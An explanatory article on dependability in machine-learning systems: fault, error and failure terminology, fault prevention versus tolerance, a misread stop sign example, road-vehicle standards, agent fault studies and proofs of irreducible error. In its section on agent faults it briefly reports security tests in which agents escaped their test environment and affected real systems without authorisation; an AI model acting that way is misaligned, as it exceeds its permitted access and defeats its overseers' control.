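# Fault prevention and fault tolerance in machine-learning systems, and the limits of improving accuracy alone

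## Faults, errors, failures and the four means of achieving dependability

Dependability, in computing, is a system's ability to keep the frequency and severity of its failures within acceptable limits. Engineers use fault prevention to try to keep faults out of a system, and fault tolerance to design the system so that any remaining faults do no harm. Airliners and spacecraft rely on both. Machine learning has reopened the question of how to divide effort between the two, because many systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as a program. A learned component can give wrong answers even when nobody made a mistake in building it.

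*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the field's terms their standard form, after work that began with a joint committee in 1980. Researchers still use them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms fault, error and failure to agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, taking many steps towards a goal.

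### Service, fault, error and failure

In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other things, whether hardware, software, people or the physical world. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine. Service is correct when it fulfils the system's purpose, and a failure is the event in which service stops being correct. A system can fail even when it meets its written specification, because the specification may describe the purpose badly.

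An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, such as a bug in the code, a flipped memory bit or a mislabelled example in the data. The definition says "judged or supposed" because one can always ask what caused the cause (why did the programmer make that mistake?), so someone has to decide where to stop. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes fault as "a concept that serves to stop recursion". A repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will stop at different places, and people disagree about where to stop for a trained model.

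Many faults stay dormant for years. A bug in the code that handles 29 February becomes active only when an input with that date makes it produce an error. An error can also have no effect, for instance when the program overwrites a wrong value before anything reads it.

A system consists of components, each of which is itself a system with its own service. When an error inside component A reaches A's output, A has failed. For component B, which takes in that output, A's failure is an external fault, and it puts an error into B's state. The same event can therefore be a failure of A and a fault for B. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, uses "activation" for the step from fault to error, "propagation" for the step from error to failure, and "causation" for the step from one system's failure to the next system's fault.

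Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that standards define "fault", "error" and "failure" inconsistently. She adopts the wording of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. This nearly reverses the 2004 order, in which a fault causes an error. Machine-learning researchers also use "error" to mean a wrong answer, so a model's "error rate" is the share of its answers that are wrong. In the 2004 terms, a wrong answer is a failure of the model, which may or may not cause a larger system to fail.

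### A misread stop sign

A driverless car approaches a junction where a branch half covers the stop sign. Its classifier, a program that sorts camera images into a fixed list of sign types, labels the sign "speed limit". The label is the service the classifier provides, and it is wrong, so the classifier has failed. For the planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed, the wrong label is an external fault. The car's internal picture of the junction now contains a speed limit and no stop sign, which is an error, though a passenger would not have noticed anything yet.

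According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on the system's structure, above all any redundancy in it, and on the system's behaviour, since it may never use the wrong part of its state. Suppose the car carries a map that lists the sign. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, maps stop signs before its cars start driving in a new area, and Waymo (2020) describes a system that compares live sensor data with the stored map. If the planner gives weight to the map entry, the car brakes and stops at the line, so the classifier's failure does not cause the car to fail. Luck can also prevent a failure. If a lorry in front stops at the junction, the car stops behind it and the wrong entry has no effect.

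Suppose instead that road workers put the sign up that morning. The map doesn't show it, nothing else contradicts the classifier's output, and the car drives on. The error has reached the car's service, so the car has failed. That failure is a new fault in the traffic at the junction, and another driver may compensate for it by braking.

A car that brakes whenever either source reports a stop sign will miss fewer signs but make more needless stops, because cameras also pick up signs that are not there. Waymo (2021) gives the examples of a reflection in a shop window and a picture on the back of a bus, and says that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can help identify these false signs. Requiring both sources to agree would reduce needless stops, but the car would miss more signs.

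Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another line of defence, a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer could stop the car in the example only if its information about the sign came from a source other than the classifier that misread it. Waymo gives no figure there for how often the layer catches a bad path.

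### The ways in which systems fail

A content failure delivers wrong information, while a timing failure delivers information too early or too late, as when the classifier recognises the stop sign correctly after the car has crossed the line. Either kind is signalled if some mechanism detects the loss of correct service and reports it. Otherwise the failure is unsignalled, and the wrong output looks like any other. The detecting mechanism can also go wrong, by raising a false alarm or by not raising an alarm when it should.

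The misread sign is an unsignalled content failure, which is hard to handle because nothing alerts the planner to it. Much of the work on fault tolerance for learned components tries to turn such failures into signalled ones. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, tested nine designs that let a classifier reject an input. The designs turned many wrong answers into rejections, which may be easier for the surrounding system to handle. They did not mainly aim to increase the number of correct answers.

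Failures also differ in severity. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found that their models often mistook a speed limit of 20 for one of 70, and a school crossing for a cycle crossing. The first error could make a car speed up dangerously. The second does little harm, because both signs mean the driver should watch out. Gao and colleagues therefore score each confusion by multiplying its probability by its severity. A plain count of wrong answers would give both errors the same weight.

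In the 2004 taxonomy, a minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, and a catastrophic failure does orders of magnitude more. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Waymo says its cars have a second onboard computer meant to bring the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the first, which is a step toward a fail-safe system. This covers only the failures that the second computer detects, and a misread sign may not look like a computer failure.

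Redundancy is vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which several redundant parts fail on the same input. For example, if a firm made its map by running the same classifier over survey photographs, the half-hidden sign could be missing from the map too, and the cross-check would not detect the error.

### Two definitions of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The second, given at the head of this section, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They added it because real systems do fail, usually more than once, and the original definition doesn't specify when a system stops being dependable. Under the second definition, a system has suffered a dependability failure when its failures exceed the acceptable level.

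A car that happens never to run a stop sign meets the second definition even if nobody had grounds to expect this, but the first definition requires such grounds. With a learned component, they are often harder to supply than the correct behavior itself, because no one can read through a trained network and check its rules line by line.

Dependability comprises availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (the ability to undergo repair and change). Security overlaps with dependability, combining availability and integrity with confidentiality. These attributes can conflict. For example, a car that stops at every doubtful sign is safer but less available. Wang and colleagues likewise note that stopping an agent can preserve safety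 but block its task. So it makes little sense to call one design "more dependable" than another without saying in which attribute and for what use.

### The four means

Fault prevention keeps faults from entering a system. In ordinary software, it includes modular design and strongly typed languages, and in hardware, it includes design rules and shielding. For a learned component, it mainly means building a more accurate model.

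Fault tolerance aims to avoid failures even when faults are present, usually by detecting an error and then recovering from it. The system can recover by rollback, returning to an earlier saved state; by compensation, using redundant information it holds to correct the error; or by rollforward, moving to a new state without the error. Rollback is possible for a database but not for a car in the middle of a junction, which can instead compensate with map data or roll forward by pulling over. A system that compensates all the time, without waiting to detect an error, is masking its faults, as when three computers vote on every output. With masking alone, one computer may stop working while the other two carry on, and no one learns that the protection is gone, so practical designs generally add detection.

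In fault removal, engineers check the system, diagnose and correct the faults they find, and then check again, because a correction can introduce a new fault. Fault removal during use is called maintenance. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures and with what consequences. Examples include an estimate of how many stop signs per million a car will miss and the severity scoring by Gao and colleagues.

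The means of achieving dependability overlap somewhat for learned components. If engineers notice that a classifier misses half-covered signs and retrain it with a few thousand more photographs of such signs, their work is both fault removal for the old model and fault prevention for the new one.

Avižienis and colleagues insist on combining all four, on the ground that each is human work and therefore imperfect. They measure the imperfection of fault tolerance by its coverage, the probability that a technique is effective given that an error or fault has occurred. In the simplest case the arithmetic is short. Let a component give a wrong output with probability p, and let a check catch a share c of the wrong outputs. Then wrong outputs get past the check with probability

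p × (1 − c).

If 1% of outputs are wrong (p) and the check catches 90% of those (c), one output in a thousand is wrong and uncaught. Prevention lowers p and tolerance raises c. Halving either p or the uncaught share, 1 − c, halves the rate of uncaught errors. The formula does not include the cost of either change. Lowering p may also change c, because a better model may leave only the hard cases, and the check may catch a smaller share of those.

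In the taxonomy, lack of coverage comes either from faults in the protective mechanism itself or from its designers' wrong assumptions about how components fail, most importantly the assumption that they fail independently.

### From spare parts to separately written programs

The idea of checking one computation against another is older than the electronic computer. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having separate people do the same computation, preferably by different methods. The first electronic machines of the late 1940s and 1950s had such unreliable parts that their builders duplicated circuits and compared the outputs, or triplicated them and took a vote. In the same years John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon developed theories for building reliable logic from less reliable components.

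Spaceflight brought these techniques together. In *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance*, Avižienis recalls that in 1958 NASA gave the Jet Propulsion Laboratory the task of building interplanetary spacecraft with no one on board to make repairs, and that missions of ten years or more were envisaged. His group designed a self-testing and self-repairing computer, STAR, and in 1967 he introduced the term "fault-tolerant" for a system that executes its programs properly despite logic faults. The laboratory model worked, but the flight model never flew because NASA cancelled the mission.

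Fault prevention was at first called "fault-intolerance". Avižienis (1975), in *Fault-tolerance and fault-intolerance*, used the term for eliminating the causes of unreliability before computing starts. He treated fault-intolerance and fault tolerance as complements and recommended a balanced allocation of resources between them.

Software made the balance harder to strike. Three identical circuits work well as a voting group because physical parts tend to wear out at different times, but three copies of a program all contain the same bugs. Programmers who wanted redundancy therefore had to write several versions independently, and Avižienis describes two ways to use them. In N-version software, several versions run and a decision procedure looks for a consensus. In a recovery block, one version runs, an acceptance test examines its output, and an alternate takes over if the output fails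 the test. The Boeing 777 and Airbus airliners have flight-control computers with diverse hardware and software. N-version software fails if a majority of the versions share the same error, and a recovery block passes on any error its test misses. Systems that combine several machine-learning models, or a model and a checker, have the same weaknesses.

### Accuracy, and the claim that it works only to a degree

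To train a model, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs of traffic signs labelled by type. A training program then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, to make its answers match the labels as closely as it can. Engineers next test the model on examples held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these test examples that the model gets right, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,033,947 training images and 233,611 test images, in 454 categories, for *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. A model with 99% accuracy on that test would misread about 2,300 images.

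Accuracy is an average over one set of test cases. A category with few images barely affects it, and a dangerous confusion counts the same as a harmless one. The measured accuracy also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Zhao and colleagues note that high benchmark accuracy does not necessarily carry over to real driving, and that models often do much worse in regions whose signs were not in their training data.

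Engineers have traditionally traced software faults to design mistakes, which better design should reduce. In *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues argue that a trained model is a statistical approximation and will work completely correctly only part of the time. Fault prevention, which here means making the model more accurate, therefore "works only to a degree", even in software without design flaws. They describe such systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", and conclude that dependable ones need fault tolerance as well. For a model that is right 99% of the time, they ask what should be done about the other 1% and where those inputs lie.

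Myllyaho and colleagues state this as background to interviews with software architects and do not test it. Their description of models as "non-deterministic" is doubtful. A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the argument has to rest on the word "approximation".

The claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no model for a hard task will ever be right every time. Few would dispute that, and Khokhar and colleagues call the always-correct classifier "a very unrealistic goal". But dependability in the second sense doesn't require perfection, and a model whose errors are rare and harmless enough might need no protection around it. The strong reading is that in demanding uses, improving accuracy alone will not bring failures down to the acceptable level, or that nobody could show that it had. This reading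 has practical consequences and needs evidence.

Mathematicians can prove that every possible model will make errors on some tasks because the available inputs do not determine the right answer. Measurements across many models show what each further gain in accuracy requires and which other properties improve with it. The number of test trials limits how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. Experimenters can also introduce faults on purpose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) did this and found that a larger model was no more tolerant of faults in the tools it called. Records of systems in use, from road accidents to the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, provide further evidence. Fault tolerance must be judged by the same kinds of evidence, since votes and checks also have error rates.

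## Where the fault lies when a trained model gives a wrong answer

Suppose the classifier labels the half-covered stop sign "speed limit" even though the training program has no bugs, every photograph has the correct label, and the car's processor works. There should be a fault behind this failure, but it is not clear what the fault is.

Engineers give three explanations. The first is that the classifier's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, contain a dormant fault that this picture activated. The second, from Myllyaho and colleagues, is that such wrong answers come from the method of fitting a model to data. The third is that the fault lies in the specification, or in someone's decision to use the classifier in conditions its designers did not intend. Because a fault is a judged cause, the definition alone cannot show which explanation is right, but other parts of the taxonomy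 help.

### A dormant fault in the weights

Avižienis and colleagues call an input that activates a dormant fault its "activation pattern", and the misread picture fits this description. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies the same scheme to trained models. It attributes wrong outputs to "insufficiencies" in the model and calls the inputs that uncover them triggering conditions.

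When a trained network gives a wrong answer, nobody can point to the fault in the way a programmer can find and correct the line of code that mishandles 29 February. The network's answer depends on many weights at once, and changing them to correct the answer for one picture can change the answers for others. Defining the fault as whatever in the weights makes this picture come out wrong only restates the failure and does not explain it.

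It is more informative to trace the weights back to the decisions that produced them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, distinguish three ways in which a trained model falls short of the function it should compute. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent that function (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs (estimation error). And the training program may not find the best weights for those data (optimisation error). Let R be the share of wrong answers a function gives, f the best possible function, h* the best one this type of model can represent, ĥ the one that fits the training data best, and h the one that training actually delivers. Then

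R(h) − R(f) = [R(h*) − R(f)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h) − R(ĥ)].

The last bracket can be negative, because weights that fit the training data less closely sometimes do better on new inputs.

Developers influence every bracket by choosing the model's size, the data and the training procedure. A firm that picks a small network because the car's computer is slow may accept a larger first bracket. Such a choice belongs to the class that Avižienis and colleagues call deliberate but non-malicious development faults, which generally result from trade-offs over performance or cost. A system can therefore have a development fault even when its code is correct and its data are clean. Avižienis and colleagues add that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

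But a decision belongs in this class only if it was a bad one. Doubling the number of photographs would probably have corrected some wrong answers, and doubling it again would have corrected a few more. Developers have to stop adding photographs at some point, and stopping is not always a mistake. None of their decisions about the model can reduce R(f), the irreducible error.

### A fault that comes with the method

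Myllyaho and colleagues call machine-learning systems faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", meaning that the faults need not come from a design flaw. They define faults as defects in components that certain inputs activate, and they write that faults are possible or even present in trained models.

The 2004 taxonomy has no obvious place for a fault of this kind. Its natural faults are all physical faults in hardware, and the rest are human-made. A human-made fault without malice comes from either a mistake or a bad decision, but a carefully trained network may misread a sign without either. One could add a new class to the taxonomy, or trace the fault to the decision to use a learned component. That decision may have been a bad one if a programmer could have written the function as a short table of rules. It is easy to defend for recognising a stop sign behind a branch, because no known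 set of written rules does this well.

A firm can also use the method as an excuse for its own mistakes. If its classifier misreads ten in every hundred signs and a rival's misreads one in every hundred on the same pictures, the method explains at most one of the firm's ten errors. The other nine come from something the firm did or failed to do.

### A gap in the specification

When a system meets its written specification and still fails, Avižienis and colleagues speak of a specification fault, such as an omission or an unwarranted assumption. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that cannot handle uncommon freeway signs because its specification left them out. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".)

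Developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write down exactly what a component should do with every input, so its written specification is bound to have gaps, and one could blame nearly any wrong answer on them. To prevent this, someone has to state the intended conditions before the failure happens. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. Their envelope covers the intended users, the expected inputs, assumptions about tools, and foreseeable drift and attacks. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack any such envelope, which makes assessing their safety intractable. For the same reason, it is hard to say that a question put to one of these models lay outside its intended use.

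The system is still partly at fault even when conditions were clearly outside the envelope. In the taxonomy, an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Suppose a car's classifier was trained for dry roads and the car drives into a snowstorm. The snow is an external fault, but the car also had no way to detect the snow and pull over. That gap is an internal fault in the design of the car, not in the classifier.

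Half-covered signs are common enough that any reasonable specification would include them, so a gap in the specification is a weak explanation for the misread stop sign. In general, the best way to locate a fault is to ask which change would have prevented the wrong answer. If more photographs of covered signs would have prevented it, it makes sense to locate the fault in training and the resulting weights. If a written requirement or a restriction on use would have prevented it, the specification was at fault. If no known change would have corrected this answer without making as many others wrong, the method is the only remaining explanation. Engineers often cannot tell which case applies until they try the changes. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses a similar rule for code, comparing the buggy program with the fixed one and classifying the fault by what the fix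 changed.

### Is a trained model deterministic?

The word "non-deterministic" does not fit a classifier with fixed weights, though Myllyaho and colleagues apply it to models in general. It conflates several different sources of variation.

Training is one source of randomness, since it usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", but they consider only systems that finish learning before they enter service. Two training runs may produce different classifiers, each deterministic. Retraining during use likewise replaces one function with another.

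A language model with fixed weights can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and commonly draws one at random. Rounding can also cause slight variation. It makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and parallel processors may not always add in the same order. In standard double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. These rounding differences normally change a classifier's answer only when two labels are nearly tied.

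For a classifier with fixed weights, then, most of the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive. Let D(x) be the probability of meeting input x, and q(x) the probability that the model answers x wrongly. The overall error rate is

p = Σ D(x) q(x), summed over all inputs x.

If the model is deterministic, every q(x) is either 0 or 1. If it samples its answers, q(x) can lie anywhere in between.

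The distinction affects which protection works. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 1%. The first is always wrong on the same 1% of inputs, and the second is wrong 1% of the time on every input. When an engineer runs each model three times and takes the majority answer, the first model's error rate stays at 1%, while the second's drops to about 0.03% if its runs err independently. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary software. Tolerating a "solid" fault, whose activation engineers can reproduce, requires separately designed versions, whereas going back and retrying with the same design can be enough for an "elusive" fault.

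The same formula bears on a disagreement about safety analysis. Khlaaf objects to applying hardware techniques such as fault trees to AI. A fault tree breaks an unwanted event down into combinations of causes, often with a probability for each, and engineers developed it for parts that break at random. Software failures, she notes, are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) nonetheless includes a sign detector's malfunction in a fault tree, while noting that this event represents insufficient performance and not a random hardware failure. Giving a deterministic component a probability is legitimate if the probability refers to the stream of inputs, but it then holds only for that stream. For example, the analysis assumes that no object in view could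 pass for the sign, so its figure would not apply in a place with many look-alikes. Khlaaf is right that such a figure does not show which inputs fail or why.

The argument that improving accuracy helps only to a degree still holds after the correction, because an approximation can be wrong in exactly the same way every time.

### Causes and remedies

Many wrong answers have more ordinary causes than the one in the opening example. The table below applies the 2004 classes to a sign classifier.

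| Cause | Example | Kind of fault | Prevention | Removal or tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | The car's software swaps the red and blue channels of each picture | Development fault | Code review, typed interfaces | Testing and a patch |
| Wrong labels | Annotators marked worn "80" signs as "30" | Development fault | A second annotator for each picture | Relabelling and retraining |
| Missing data | The training set has no half-covered signs | Development fault, by omission | Planned data collection | Retraining; until then, a cross-check against the map |
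| Changed conditions | A country introduces a new sign | External fault | A specification that anticipates new signs | Input monitoring, a fallback, then retraining |
| Hostile input | Someone puts stickers on a sign so that the car misreads it | Malicious external fault that exploits a vulnerability | Training on altered signs, which reduces the vulnerability | A second source of information, such as the map |
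| Hardware fault | Radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | Physical fault | Shielding | Error-correcting memory, reloading the weights |

Measuring accuracy on a standard test set often fails to reveal several of these causes. If the test pictures bypass the car's camera software, the test will miss the swapped colours. If the same annotators labelled the test set, it may count a wrong "30" as correct. Last year's score also doesn't cover a sign introduced since then.

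*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2019) lists 92 types of fault, drawn from 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and from interviews with 20 developers. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95% said they had ever encountered problems with training data, compared with an average of 66% across all categories. These figures do not show how many failures in use each type of fault causes.

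### When retraining counts as prevention

Retraining appears in several rows of the table, and which of the four means it belongs to depends on when and why it happens. Developers who collect photographs of half-covered signs before training the first model are preventing a fault. If they find the weakness in testing and retrain before release, they are removing a fault during development. For maintenance after release, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish corrective maintenance, which deals with faults that have produced reported errors, from preventive maintenance, which finds faults before they cause errors in normal operation. Retraining after a car misreads a sign is corrective. For a second fleet that has not yet met such a sign, the same update is preventive, because preventive maintenance also covers faults that have caused errors in similar systems.

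Rechecking after a correction is harder for a model than for a patched program, because a patch may alter only a few lines, while retraining can change every weight. Suppose a car's model misreads 2,300 test images, and retraining corrects 800 of them but spoils 300 that the old model read correctly. The error count falls to 1,800, but if the 300 include stop signs and the 800 were parking signs, the more accurate model may be the more dangerous one. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and say that evidence for a system's reliability expires when the model changes. Myllyaho and colleagues go further and say there is no real way of knowing, before deployment, whether a retrained model works adequately. That seems too strong, since tests before release can show a great deal, although they cannot cover every input the model will receive.

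### What the standards call a fault

The standards disagree on whether the misread stop sign involves a fault. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the standard that Khlaaf follows, the error behind a fault is either a human action that produces an incorrect result or an erroneous state of the system. If no one made a mistake, there is a fault only if the weights count as an erroneous state. The same standard defines failure to include the inability to perform "within specified limits". If the classifier is required to be 99% accurate and reaches 99.2%, one could argue that a single misread sign is not even a failure of the classifier, although the car may still run the stop sign.

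*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a machine-learning error more narrowly, as a mistake in the code of a machine-learning component. By that definition, the misread sign involves no error because the code that produced it was correct.

Standards for road vehicles avoid the problem by using a different term. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while its companion ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the performance of the electronic elements that implement it. The term covers both a missing requirement and an inadequate classifier, and nobody has to decide whether anyone made a mistake. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is less demanding than the absence of wrong answers.

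ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both approaches to AI, treating malfunctions much as ISO 26262 does and insufficiencies much as ISO 21448 does. Its scope lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". The misread stop sign would be an output insufficiency, the swapped colours a systematic error, and the flipped bit a random hardware error. The vocabulary is still changing. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, a project that entered the work programme in October 2026, is meant to define terms for a series of standards, and its scope refers only to "AI errors".

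### Faults in agents

Agents have many more parts that could be at fault. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sampled 385 of 13,602 resolved issues and code changes from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted the faults into 34 types. The largest group, with 155 faults, involved infrastructure problems such as incompatible software libraries and poor exception handling. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch of data formats, often between the loosely structured text a model produces and the strict format the next program expects. Changes in outside libraries came next, at about 22%.

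The study is good evidence about what maintainers fix, but its sampling makes it unsafe to conclude that agents rarely fail because the model was wrong. The researchers started from closed issues and merged code changes, and they filtered out reports that nobody could reproduce. A wrong answer from a language model often leaves nothing to repair in the agent's code, and it may not recur on a second attempt, so most such answers would probably never enter the sample. Of the 145 practitioners who reviewed the taxonomy, 83.8% said it covered the faults they had met, but some suggested adding "semantic failures".

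Pan and colleagues count a wrong prediction as a failure at the level of technical components, the lowest of their four levels. The other three are the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. They apply the scheme to security tests in which agents found a way out of their test environment, kept going past the intended boundary and affected real systems without authorisation, while the people running the tests had weak oversight of the environment. An investigator could reasonably name a cause at any of the four levels as the fault, and each would lead to a different repair.

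They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning that led to it was unsound. In the 2004 terms, the unsound reasoning would usually be an error that did not reach the service, unless the user also relies on the reasoning.

### What depends on the choice

If every wrong answer is evidence of a fault, preventing all faults would require perfect accuracy. That is impossible on any task with irreducible error, so prevention "works only to a degree" on those tasks. This claim is true, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular car is safe enough.

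If only mistakes and bad decisions count as faults, a developer could in principle prevent all of them and still have a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The claim as worded would then be false, because prevention would be complete. But the practical conclusion would be stronger, because no amount of care in development would remove the remaining errors. Myllyaho and colleagues equate fault prevention with building a more accurate model, so they need the broad sense of "fault", in which the weights can be faulty even if nobody did anything wrong.

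The choice also affects records and responsibility. A company that logs only defects in code could report zero faults for a classifier that misreads 2,300 test images. If it attributes those misreadings to the weights, the work of addressing them falls to the team that trains the model. If it attributes them to the specification, the work falls to whoever sets the requirements, and if it attributes them to the method, the work falls to the engineers who design the rest of the car. The broad sense is more useful for comparing prevention with tolerance, because the planner receives the same wrong label whoever is responsible.

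## Mathematical results: errors that no model can avoid

Mathematicians can prove in several ways that a model must give wrong answers even if nobody made a mistake in building it. These proofs support the weak reading of the claim by Myllyaho and colleagues with almost no further argument. The strong reading also requires showing that the lowest achievable error rate is higher than the application allows. Suppose a car may misread at most one sign in a million. Improving accuracy alone cannot meet that target if every possible classifier misreads at least one sign in a thousand, but it might if all we know is that every classifier misreads some sign.

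### Inputs that do not settle the answer

From far enough away, a camera may record the same blurred image for a "30" sign and an "80" sign. No classifier can then tell the signs apart, because it receives the same input for both.

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the right answer is y when the input is x. A classifier that answers y is right with probability P(y|x), so it does best by giving the most probable answer, and it is then wrong with probability 1 − max_y P(y|x). Averaging over the inputs, in the proportions in which they arrive, gives the irreducible error:

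R* = E[1 − max_y P(y|x)].

Choosing between answers at random does not help, because an average of several probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them.

Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs. For 900 of them the picture settles the answer. The other 100 all produce the same smudge, and 70 of these are "80" signs and 30 are "30" signs. The best classifier answers "80" to every smudge and is wrong 30 times, so

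R* = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 3%.

A larger network or ten times as many photographs would not change R*, but a better lens would lower it. If the lens turns 80 of the 100 smudges into clear pictures and the remaining 20 keep the same 70:30 split, R* falls to 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. An extra input can never raise R*, because a classifier can ignore it. Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. A map that lists the signs is also an extra input, so a car that uses one can have a lower irreducible error than the classifier inside it.

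The most accurate answer is not always the safest. Suppose that reading a "30" as "80" does ten times as much harm as the reverse, and that a smudged sign has a 30% chance of being a "30" and a 70% chance of being an "80". Answering "80" then causes 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm on average, and answering "30" causes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A classifier that answers "30" to smudged signs is therefore safer, although it is wrong on 7% of all signs and one that answers "80" is wrong on only 3%.

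Language models can also lack the input they need to answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The question alone does not determine which answer is right. Asking the user what they meant would add the missing input.

The formula alone does not give the size of R* for a real task, because calculating it requires knowing P(y|x). A camera hardly ever records exactly the same picture twice, so nobody can count how often one picture went with different signs. For many tasks R* is zero because the input fully determines the answer, as when checking whether a number is prime, whether a chess move is legal or whether a sharp close-up shows a stop sign. Any errors on such tasks must have another cause. Even where R* is positive, it may be too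 small to matter. If the smudge turned up once in ten million signs, with the same split, R* would be three in a hundred million, far below the car's target of one in a million.

### A limited number of examples

A trained model normally does worse than R*. The excess is the sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation error, which are the three brackets in the formula from Delseny and colleagues. The theory is quite different for each error.

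Approximation error can be large, and no amount of data will remove it. Kalai and colleagues prove this for the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but a trigram model predicts from "out of" alone in both cases. If the two openings are equally common and these are the only choices, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole opening can avoid this error.

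Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Errors like this are a good argument for prevention, since a better model avoided them.

Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a type of model has H possible settings of its weights, and developers choose the setting that best fits n independent examples from the conditions of use. For any single setting, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on the examples lies far from its true error rate. Adding up these chances over all H settings shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the estimation error is at most

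2 √( ln(2H/η) / 2n ).

Quadrupling the number of examples halves this limit. Because it is an upper limit, it cannot prove that errors must occur. For large networks, it is also useless as a guarantee. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2 to the power of 8 million possible settings. With the 1,033,947 training images that Zhao and colleagues assembled, the limit is about 3.3, but no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. Real networks can do far better than this because real signs have regularities that the calculation ignores.

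Optimisation error has no general lower limit above zero. A longer search can in principle find the best weights, although it may take impractically long.

The best-known negative result about learning from examples is the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are 2m possible inputs, each with a right answer of yes or no, and a learning method is given the right answers for at most m of them. Of all the ways to assign answers to the inputs that fit those examples, half make the answer to a given unseen input yes and half make it no. Averaged over these assignments, the method is therefore wrong on unseen inputs half the time. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error rate is at least a quarter if all inputs are equally likely. So for every learning method there is some assignment on which it does at least this badly, even though each input determines its answer and R* is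 zero.

The theorem's weakness is that it averages over all possible tasks. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign the answers, nearly all of which follow no pattern. A rule such as "it is a stop sign if it is red and has eight sides" is a rare exception, and a method that favours short rules could learn it from a handful of examples. Nobody builds a classifier for a task picked at random from all 2¹⁰²⁴. The theorem therefore shows that a learning method has to make assumptions that suit its task, but it does not establish a minimum error rate for reading road signs.

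Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) draw much the same lesson for language in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They use the theorem to show that no fixed amount of training data guarantees a low error rate for every possible set of right answers and every distribution of inputs. They conclude that researchers should stop looking for universal guarantees and make stronger assumptions that reflect how natural language works.

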